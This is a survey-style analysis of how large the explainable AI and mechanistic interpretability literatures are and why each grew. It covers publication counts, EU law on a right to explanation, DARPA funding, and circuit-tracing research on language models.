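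Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe their Web of Science results for "mechanistic interpretability" as accurate but sparse, meaning high precision and low recall. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give some idea of how low the recall is. They analysed 2023 and 2024 papers from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They kept papers whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or the matching nouns, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each was mainly about explaining machine learning models. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 remaining papers and classed 19%, or about 117, as mechanistic interpretability.

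Web of Science returned 32 papers for the same two years from every outlet it covers. If 117 is right, that search had a recall of at most 27%, and probably well below that, since the 117 papers come from only three conferences. The language model makes mistakes. Moshkovitz and colleagues agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, which is a small sample. But even if a third of the 117 papers were misclassified, the Web of Science search would have missed more than half of the rest.

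### How large the explainable AI literature is

A single phrase also misses many papers on explainable AI. Jacovi dealt with this by building a collection in five steps, using the academic search engine Semantic Scholar:

1. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found 3,101 papers.
2. Reading lists and collections that other researchers had put together added 766.
3. Jacovi went through the 2,000 works that these papers cited most and picked out the XAI papers by hand, which added 648.
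4. Software followed the citations and references of every paper collected so far, kept whatever passed the keyword test, and repeated this until nothing new turned up. This added 709.
5. A final check removed 25 papers that didn't belong.

The collection, made in December 2022, contained 5,199 papers. Each paper had to match at least two of 20 keywords, including "explainability", "feature importance" and "counterfactual explanation", because papers with only one match had proved too hard to filter. In a random sample of 100 papers from the first step, 99 were relevant.

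The first step achieved this precision by giving up recall. It found 3,101 of the eventual 5,199 papers, so its recall was at most about 60%, and any papers that all five steps missed would lower that figure. The rule was especially likely to miss mechanistic papers. "Mechanistic interpretability" contains only one of the 20 terms, "interpretability", so a paper on circuits needed a second one, such as "saliency", to be included at this step.

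Computer science is by far the largest field in the collection, and overall growth follows it. Outside computer science, growth was strongest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Medicine grew exponentially, and the same three years stand out when Jacovi excludes medicine too. The share of papers with authors from at least two fields also rose, apart from an unusual year in 2016. Jacovi warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the field's own terms, and that 2022 is incomplete because some proceedings appeared late. Because the collection favours computer science, it would tend to understate growth in other fields, which makes that growth more believable.

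In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched 12 of the main computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with title words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and removed 112 companion papers, such as workshop papers and tutorials. They then kept only original work that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model, which left 361 papers, about 60% of the original 606.

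These 361 papers include five from 2014 and three from 2015. The yearly number rose steadily from 2016, with a marked increase in 2018. Nauta and colleagues didn't see the exponential growth that an earlier review by Adadi and Berrada had reported, except at a few conferences such as ACL and ICML. The choice of outlets probably explains much of the difference, because a fixed list of computer science conferences excludes the medical and business journals where much of the later growth took place. Nauta and colleagues also stopped at 2020, before the years with large totals in Web of Science.

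Totals for the whole XAI literature vary just as much. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) report two earlier totals: 13,961 Web of Science records analysed by Celepkolu and colleagues in 2025, and 4,781 Scopus records used by Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring explainable AI*. Celepkolu and colleagues found growth of about 62% from 2023 to 2024, not far from the 54% in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's counts. These growth estimates seem more reliable than the totals, since two searches can miss different numbers of papers and still show the same trend.

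The new search by Shrinivasa and colleagues in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, returned 3,000 documents. They removed duplicates, incomplete records and irrelevant papers, which left 1,521. Their search terms included "XAI" and "explainability" and should have matched far more than 3,000 papers, so the round number suggests a download limit. The papers they kept average 123 citations each, which also suggests that the sample favors well-known work. The number of papers per year peaked in 2023 and 2024. They attribute the drop in 2025 to records that OpenAlex hadn't yet added. Counts like this are usually too low for the most recent year.

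### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The number of papers with "mechanistic interpretability" as a keyword nearly quadrupled in 2025 at five AI conferences, which together grew by 38% that year. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 main-conference papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL (computational linguistics) and CVPR (computer vision). They found this keyword for 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

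Even these figures leave out much of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban took keywords only from titles and, where available, authors' keyword lists, so they didn't count a paper on attention heads that uses the label only in its introduction. They found 40 papers at five conferences for 2023 and 2024, while Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to identify 117 at three of those conferences. By that comparison, searching for the keyword finds at most about a third of the relevant papers. Some of the 2025 jump may also come from researchers who were already doing such work and started using the name.

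Khanbayov and Kurban project that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year at these conferences by 2027. They selected the topic using signs that a surge may be coming, including recent appearance, rapid growth and presence at several conferences. When they tested these signs on older data, they flagged 71 topics as of 2022, and 19 of those had at least tripled by 2025, a precision of 27%. Thirty topics tripled in all, so the recall was 63%. The signs are therefore weak evidence that a topic will triple, although their precision was twice that of random picking.

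The test missed some topics, including "interpretability" in general, which had been around too long to count as new. Its yearly number of papers reached 4.4 times the 2022 level, while the five conferences grew 2.3-fold. The rise of mechanistic work was thus part of a wider increase in interpretability research at these conferences.

Looser searches give much larger numbers for XAI. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus for papers with pairs of terms in the title, abstract or keywords. "Machine learning" and "interpretable" gave 8,097 publications for 2025. A second pair gave 7,767, though the article is inconsistent about whether its second term was "explainable" or "interpretability". The two results can't be added, because many papers will contain both pairs.

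The count of 8,097 is about four times the Web of Science count for "explainable artificial intelligence" a year earlier. Some of the difference will be real growth and some will come from the change of database, but the looser search wording probably matters most. For example, a paper on predicting the strength of concrete would match the search if its abstract mentioned that the model is interpretable, even if the paper didn't study explanations. Palar and colleagues call their numbers approximate and indicative.

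A loose definition can make the count of mechanistic interpretability papers even larger. For *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 13,000 papers and blog posts on AI mechanisms as background reading for an AI system that proposes and runs interpretability experiments. Most came from OpenAlex, and the blog posts came mainly from Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. The team sorted the material by the part of the model under study, the application and the method, reasoning that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different words, so a word search misses the connection. Three people checked 100 random records and found more than 90% accurate.

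That total almost equals the 13,961 records on explainable AI that Celepkolu and colleagues took from Web of Science, but the fields aren't necessarily the same size. The accuracy check tests only the records that the team included, not how many relevant ones they missed. More importantly, 13,000 studies is far more than any search for the field's name has found, so the collection must include much of what other researchers would call NLP interpretability or explainable AI. This makes it closer to an inventory of everything useful for studying the inside of a model.

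Counts of preprints from 2026 also need correcting because researchers are posting more papers on almost everything. Contaldi (2026) found that monthly submissions to arXiv had grown by about 9% a year for three decades before two breaks in the trend. The first, in mid-2022, predates ChatGPT and came from the expansion of AI research within computer science. The second coincides with the arrival of agentic AI, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It is largest in mathematics, where submissions doubled within a year. If preprints on mechanistic interpretability doubled over the same period, the increase alone wouldn't show that interest in the subject had doubled. The correction matters more for mechanistic interpretability than for explainable AI because much of the work on mechanistic interpretability appears outside journals.

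### The range of size ratios

The next table compares the main counts. The explainable AI figure in the conference row excludes mechanistic papers, which Moshkovitz and colleagues treat as part of explainable AI.

| What the count covers | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases in Web of Science, 2023–2024 | 3,237 | 32 | 101 to 1 |
| The same XAI count, but mechanistic papers at three conferences | 3,237 | 117 | 28 to 1 |
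| Loose XAI search in Scopus, mechanistic keyword at five conferences, 2025 | 8,097 | 100 | 81 to 1 |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2024 | 500 | 117 | 4 to 1 |

The ratio of 28 to one corrects only the mechanistic count. The explainable AI count still relies on a phrase that also misses many papers. If that phrase had the same 27% recall, the ratio would go back up to about 100. On the other hand, the 117 mechanistic papers exclude work that appeared only at other conferences, in workshops or on blogs. The 2025 row has a similar problem. If the mechanistic keyword still found only a third of the relevant papers, the true count would be about 300, and the ratio would drop from 81 to 27.

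Explainable AI probably produced between 25 and 100 times as much research as mechanistic interpretability from 2023 to 2025. The lower end is more plausible if blog posts and workshop papers count, and the upper end if only formally published work does. The 2022 ratio of 311 to one is unreliable because it rests on only three mechanistic interpretability papers.

At the leading machine learning conferences, explainable AI papers outnumbered mechanistic interpretability papers by about 4 to one, but the ratio is lower for some comparisons. Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 18% of their 617 papers as feature attribution and 19% as mechanistic interpretability. Another 31% were about concept-based explanations, a group that includes sparse autoencoders and overlaps with the mechanistic papers to an unknown extent. If all of these counted as mechanistic, the overall ratio would fall to between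 2 to one and parity.

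## Regulation, public funding and applications behind explainable AI

The evidence suggests that law and applications helped explainable AI (XAI) grow after 2016, perhaps most in Europe, but it doesn't show that they were the main cause. People often attribute the growth to outside demand. European law seemed to require explanations, the US military paid for research on them, and hospitals and banks wanted them before trusting a model. But in the same period, deep learning spread, researchers released LIME and SHAP, and AI research in general grew rapidly.

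### A disputed right to explanation

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The refusal of a loan is a typical case. Three passages matter for explanation:

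- Article 22(3) requires safeguards, which include at least the right to bring in a human, to state one's point of view and to contest the decision.
- Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but aren't binding.
- Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and expected consequences.

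In a 2016 preprint, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a "right to explanation". Government bodies and news outlets made the same claim. A year later, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it would not.

Wachter and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. Before a lender decides, it can tell applicants what kinds of data the scoring system uses and how a score affects the interest rate. After the decision, it can tell one applicant her own score, which of her data counted and how heavily. Wachter and colleagues hold that the GDPR requires only the general kind of explanation, which they call a "right to be informed". An explicit right to have a specific decision explained appears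 only in Recital 71, which is not binding. An earlier draft of the law had included such a right, and they infer that legislators left it out on purpose. Even if Recital 71 were binding, it would have covered few cases, because Article 22 applies only to fully automated decisions with serious effects.

If they were right, the GDPR didn't require explanations of specific decisions, the kind that most XAI methods, including LIME and SHAP, produce. Other legal scholars replied that the plain text does support a right to explanation. A 2018 post on the Oxford Law Blogs points out that a company can tell people which criteria it uses only if it knows them, so to that extent its model can't be a black box. This holds on either reading, so even the narrow one gave companies some reason to want explanation tools.

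*The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law journal article, still describes the right as contested under the GDPR. But *Healthcare Trust Evolution with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of medical publications, lists the GDPR among the reasons for XAI and presents the right to explanation as settled. Researchers' beliefs about the law may have mattered more to the field's growth than what the law required.

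### The 2025 ruling on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score, and it claimed that this was a trade secret.

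The CJEU's judgment describes how little she learned. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even indicated a very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that the company should disclose much more:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
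- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. XAI researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the judgment also rejects a complex formula or a detailed step-by-step description,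 because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

The CJEU found that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of their own case, which largely overturns Wachter and colleagues' conclusion that it covered only the general workings of a system. The ruling also favours explainable AI over mechanistic interpretability as a way to comply, because a customer who received a circuit diagram of the scoring network would presumably be no better off than one who received the formula. But LIME might not meet the requirement to explain what the company "actually" did, since its coefficients describe a simple substitute for the model.

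Web of Science was already adding almost 2,000 XAI papers a year by the time of the ruling. The law may have driven that growth, but lawyers still disagreed during that period about what it required.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in June 2024, contains an explicit right to explanation. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system in any of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act except one. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk has the current text on its page *Article 86*.

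Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 matters only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law from July of that year, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, it delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows as unchanged.

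People may still struggle to use the right before December 2027. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86 too, so a bank could keep using a credit model from 2025 without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. It's uncertain whether courts would accept these arguments, and the GDPR applies in the meantime.

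The Act also doesn't specify what a good explanation looks like. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual written for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs, warns companies that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions on how to comply. It names credit scoring and health and life insurance among the likely uses. The vagueness of Article 86 may well create work for XAI researchers, but any effect would appear in papers from 2024 onwards, so it can't explain the earlier growth.

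### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence in 2017. *Healthcare Trust Evolution* describes the programme's goal as combining models that are easier to explain with effective ways of presenting the explanations, so that people who work with AI systems can understand and manage them and trust them to the right degree. The programme was meant for a system's users, such as an analyst deciding whether to act on its warning, whereas the GDPR protects people affected by a decision.

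Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted XAI papers using the same phrase as the programme's name, and their yearly total jumped in 2018. DARPA probably helped to spread the label, which makes DARPA's effect on the research itself harder to judge, because counting the phrase doesn't distinguish new work from older work under a new name.

DARPA's grants could hardly have paid for the thousands of papers published each year across medicine, law and business. The agency may have had a wider influence by making the subject respectable or by funding early work that others built on. The United States produces more interpretability papers than any other country, but this is weak evidence for the DARPA programme's influence because the country also leads in other areas of AI safety research.

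### Demand from medicine and credit scoring

Doctors have practical reasons to want explanations. A clinical decision support system recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor who sees only the recommendation may rely on it too much or too little. If the system also shows which part of a scan or which test result led to the recommendation, the doctor can compare that with their own judgement. *Healthcare Trust Evolution* lists five situations that call for XAI:

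- A customer needs an explanation to make an informed decision.
- A wrong decision could have serious consequences, such as unnecessary surgery.
- A mistake would cause needless cost, health risks or trauma, as when a system misclassifies a malignant tumour.
- Experts have to check a new hypothesis that came from the AI.
- The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation.

Only the last of these depends on a law. The article takes these needs from earlier research, not from a survey of doctors, so it is better evidence of how researchers justify their work than of what hospitals asked for.

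The same article analysed 171 open-access papers on XAI in medicine that appeared in Scopus from 2019 to 2022. The United States had the largest output, with 109 research articles. US hospitals aren't generally subject to the GDPR, so medical demand for XAI doesn't seem to depend on European law. The sample excludes paywalled papers and is too small to show what share of the growth in XAI came from medicine. In Jacovi's larger collection, growth outside computer science peaked in the same years with or without the medical papers, so medicine was one of several fields taking up XAI at the same time.

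In finance, *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI* (Rejeb, Rejeb and Treiblmaier, 2026) reviews 90 peer-reviewed articles from Scopus and Web of Science. The reviewers used software to group the articles by similarity of content. The largest group dealt with credit risk and financial decision support, and smaller ones covered subjects such as asset pricing, trading and automated valuation. The reviewers weren't surprised that credit dominated, but they were surprised by how much. A refused loan affects a particular person, who may want to know the reason or challenge the decision.

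Rejeb and colleagues advise banks to treat explainability as more than a "regulatory checkbox", because they think it can also reveal bias, help staff explain decisions to customers and make models easier to supervise. Banks that agree would have some use for XAI even if the law didn't require it. The review also suggests that research is gradually moving from explaining finished models to building models that are understandable from the start, which would make tools like LIME less necessary.

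Ninety articles is few compared with the whole XAI literature, even allowing for a strict selection. Credit scoring is the field's favourite example and the subject of its leading court case, but it may not account for many of its papers.

### Growth in Europe and the United States

The best-known evidence for an effect of the GDPR comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by their citation links. A cluster can include papers that a phrase search would miss because they use different words for the same subject.

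Toner and Acharya looked for research on interpretability, robustness (making systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want it to do). They started with a keyword search. For interpretability, the keywords were "transparency" and words beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". They found 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and narrowed the set to 13. They then checked random samples of titles and abstracts and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers were relevant.

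Two of the eight were about interpretability:

| Subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques for making machine learning models, especially neural networks, more interpretable | 3,521 | 86% |
| Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |

The shares have a margin of error of 10 percentage points. At those shares, about 4,200 of the 5,004 papers would be relevant, somewhat fewer than Jacovi collected by other means. Toner and Acharya warn that deciding what counted as interpretability took far more judgement than it did for robustness. For instance, they excluded a mixed cluster on language models.

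Interpretability research grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. The United States published the most, with the EU a close second and China much further behind. In robustness research, China's output also grew rapidly, while the EU's did not stand out from the rest of the world's. Toner and Acharya call the GDPR "one possible reason" for Europe's strong position in interpretability. They note that lawyers disagreed about the right to explanation, but suggest that the mere prospect of a legal duty may have sped up European research.

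The comparison with robustness supports them to some extent, because if Europe were simply good at AI research, one would expect it to do about equally well in both areas. But the EU also came second in reward learning, which the GDPR is unlikely to explain, although the EU's output there had grown little in recent years.

Timing provides less support, because robustness research also took off around 2017. Most of that research dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and a right to explanation can't account for its growth. The regional figures are also unclear because Toner and Acharya grouped the United Kingdom, which belonged to the EU until 2020 and was subject to the GDPR, with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which were outside the law.

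### Deep learning, easy tools and a growing literature

Interpretability and robustness grew together because of the success of deep learning. Neural networks with many layers became the standard method for tasks like image recognition in the 2010s, and they are both hard to interpret and easy to fool. Toner and Acharya make a similar point about reward learning, which grew less sharply because it depended more on robotics, where interest had been steadier. The areas most closely tied to deep learning thus grew the most sharply, whether or not a law applied to them.

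Citations to early work support the same conclusion. The most cited paper in the two interpretability clusters is Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 work on visualising what an image classifier has learned, which has more than twice as many citations as the next. It appeared two years before the EU adopted the GDPR and concerned a technical puzzle about a new type of network.

The LIME preprint came out two months before the GDPR was adopted, and SHAP followed the next year. Drafts of the regulation were already public, so it could still have influenced LIME. But both methods also made XAI papers much easier to write. A medical team that had already trained a model to predict strokes could add explanations without redesigning it. This probably helps explain how XAI spread so far beyond computer science, although the team would still need a reason to think that doctors or reviewers wanted explanations.

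Some of the growth reflects the growth of AI research as a whole. Toner and Acharya counted over 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, and their two interpretability clusters made up about 0.3% of that total. This figure is for one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the share was rising. In Khanbayov and Kurban's more recent conference counts, the share of papers with the keyword "interpretability" rose by a factor of about 1.9 between 2022 and 2025. Law, applications, tools and other factors specific to the subject have to account for that rise in share, and the general growth of AI research accounts for the rest of the growth in papers. The increase in share could be quite different for the years just after 2016, because the field was starting from almost nothing.

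Part of XAI is also much older than any of these events. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, an early study of the literature, found that about a third of contributions came from researchers in fuzzy logic, a subject that goes back to the 1960s. Fuzzy logic lets statements be true to a degree. A system for assessing loans might contain the rule "if debt is high and income is low, then risk is high". For one applicant, "debt is high" might be true to degree 0.8 and "income is low" to degree 0.6. A common convention takes the smaller number when two conditions must both hold:

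$$\min(0.8,\;0.6)=0.6$$

The rule therefore applies with strength 0.6, and the system combines it with its other rules to reach a result. Because people can read these rules directly, researchers were using them to work on understandable AI long before the GDPR or DARPA's programme. When the new label became popular, they had results ready to publish under it. The one-third share is large, and it will have depended on how broadly the study defined XAI. The later boom was much bigger than this early literature, so the finding explains part of the field's origins but little of its rapid growth.

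### Evidence that could separate the causes

Yearly totals can't separate the causes because so much happened between 2016 and 2018. A better test of the GDPR would compare Europe with the United States after correcting for the growth of all AI research in each place:

$$\text{relative growth}=\frac{\text{EU interpretability growth}\,/\,\text{EU AI growth}}{\text{US interpretability growth}\,/\,\text{US AI growth}}$$

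Suppose, using invented numbers, that interpretability papers increased tenfold in the EU and eightfold in the US, while all AI research grew 2.5-fold in the EU and twofold in the US. The EU's larger increase in interpretability papers would then reflect its faster growth in AI research overall, since (10/2.5)/(8/2) = 1. In real data, a ratio well above 1 after 2016 but not before would be good evidence that the GDPR had an effect. A ratio already above 1 before 2016 would suggest an older European strength, perhaps in fuzzy logic. The test would probably understate the GDPR's effect, because US companies with European customers also have to follow it.

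Comparing applications within the same country avoids some of these problems. The GDPR covers decisions about people, such as those on credit, jobs and insurance, but not predictions of concrete strength or machine failure. Researchers working on either kind of application can use LIME and SHAP, and both kinds benefited from deep learning. If the law was a major cause of XAI's growth, papers about decisions on people should have increased faster than the others. Nobody seems to have made this comparison systematically, but thousands of engineering and science papers match loose searches for interpretable machine learning, which suggests that much of the growth had little to do with the law.

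DARPA's direct contribution would be easier to measure, since researchers usually name their funders. An analyst could count the papers that acknowledge the programme, then count the papers that cite them to roughly gauge its wider influence. For LIME and SHAP, the most useful measure is the share of applied papers that use either tool without developing a new method. Counting papers that mention the GDPR in their introductions would be less useful, because authors can cite a law to justify work they would have done anyway.

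The 2025 ruling is a better test of whether legal demands influence what researchers study than the GDPR's adoption. LIME and SHAP were already standard tools when the CJEU ruled, and the court singled out a particular kind of explanation. If legal demands do have this influence, European papers on counterfactual explanations of credit decisions should increase faster after February 2025 than XAI papers on other subjects.

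## Laboratories, forums and funders behind mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability grew without the legal and commercial demand that helped explainable AI (XAI) spread. A few researchers at OpenAI started it, and some of them carried on at Anthropic. Worry about catastrophic risks from AI brought in grants and newcomers. The companies that build large AI models set much of the research agenda, and people often call the field lab-centred, but people outside those companies write a good deal of the literature.

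### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The Circuits articles, for which Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series. All six authors worked at OpenAI. They proposed to study the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and even weight by weight, much as biologists began to study cells once they had microscopes. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

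1. Features are the basic units of a neural network.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

After studying neurons for thousands of hours, the team believed most of them were understandable. Some were polysemantic, including one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which researchers can't consider separately.

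Olah wanted to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, which were meeting growing scepticism by 2020. The contrast made sense to an audience that thought mainly about images. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any computational linguistics conference. Studying circuits was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had already spent years examining neurons, attention heads and activations.

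The project was fairly open for a company effort. The team invited readers to join it on Distill's Slack chat. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Thread*, the series' home page, that they expected to add authors as the collection grew.

Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, and started a new series on the site Transformer Circuits. They switched from studying image classifiers to studying transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their reports on induction heads, on how networks pack many features into few neurons, and on sparse autoencoders became standard reading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls Olah one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic research programme to understand how neural networks work internally. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own company's research, but Barez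 and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, also trace the modern field to Olah's articles.

### Other laboratories, start-ups and universities

Topics can spread from one company to the rest of the field, as sparse autoencoders did after Anthropic's 2023 report on them. Within about a year, OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models. EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as an online group of volunteers, released autoencoders for every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. These releases let outsiders study features without training an autoencoder first.

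A team outside the large laboratories published the same idea as Anthropic in the same year, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. One author, Lee Sharkey, was at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The lead author, Hoagy Cunningham, was at Anthropic by 2025, which shows that large companies can take up an outside idea by hiring the people behind it.

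Start-ups and university groups have since joined the field. Goodfire, founded in 2024, develops commercial interpretability tools. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features researchers have found in open models. David Bau's group at Northeastern University co-wrote the study that located facts in GPT-2 XL, and Max Tegmark leads a group at MIT.

### Tracing a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

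In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the best-known laboratory study of 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. They wanted to follow the intermediate steps between a prompt and the model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which uses a tool called a cross-layer transcoder.

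A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a set of activations from a few features. The transcoder instead learns to predict what each MLP will output from what goes into it, again using only a few active features. It can therefore stand in for the MLPs. For layer ℓ it computes

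$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\bigr),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here x is the model's activations at that layer, a is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the predicted output of the MLP. The W's are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because the sum lets a feature at one layer contribute to the outputs of all later layers. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate output and few active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

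For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

which is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of the connection. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. The researchers label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings. Finally, they change some of these features in the real model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

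One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku correctly answered Austin. It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin and another through features for Texas. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer.

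In another experiment, the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing those features at the line break changed the final word, while changing them elsewhere had no effect. The team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

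Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one word to another. The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as that model on 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest predictions.

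*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small artificial model whose workings were known, the transcoder could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step paths and still match the output. This kind of error would hide the Texas step, so it doesn't count against the Dallas result. But it makes a graph with only direct paths weak evidence that a model takes no intermediate steps.

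### Computing power and access to weights

The method needs a lot of computing power, though less than one might expect for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training a transcoder for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
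| Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, these runs would cost about $630 and $11,500, either of which a university group could afford. The largest run for Haiku used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of features times the number of tokens, so even if Haiku had the same dimensions as the larger Gemma model, its run would have needed over 30 times as much computing, or about 120,000 H100 hours. By this rough extrapolation, the experiment is beyond most academic budgets.

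Funding alone wouldn't have made the study possible, because the method requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so only its staff or people it gave access could have done the study. Outsiders can repeat the method only on open models.

Several new versions of the software soon appeared, according to a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released one for small Gemma and Llama models, and EleutherAI released its own. A free version on Neuronpedia had produced over 7,000 graphs by the time of the review. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters used the same two routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct.

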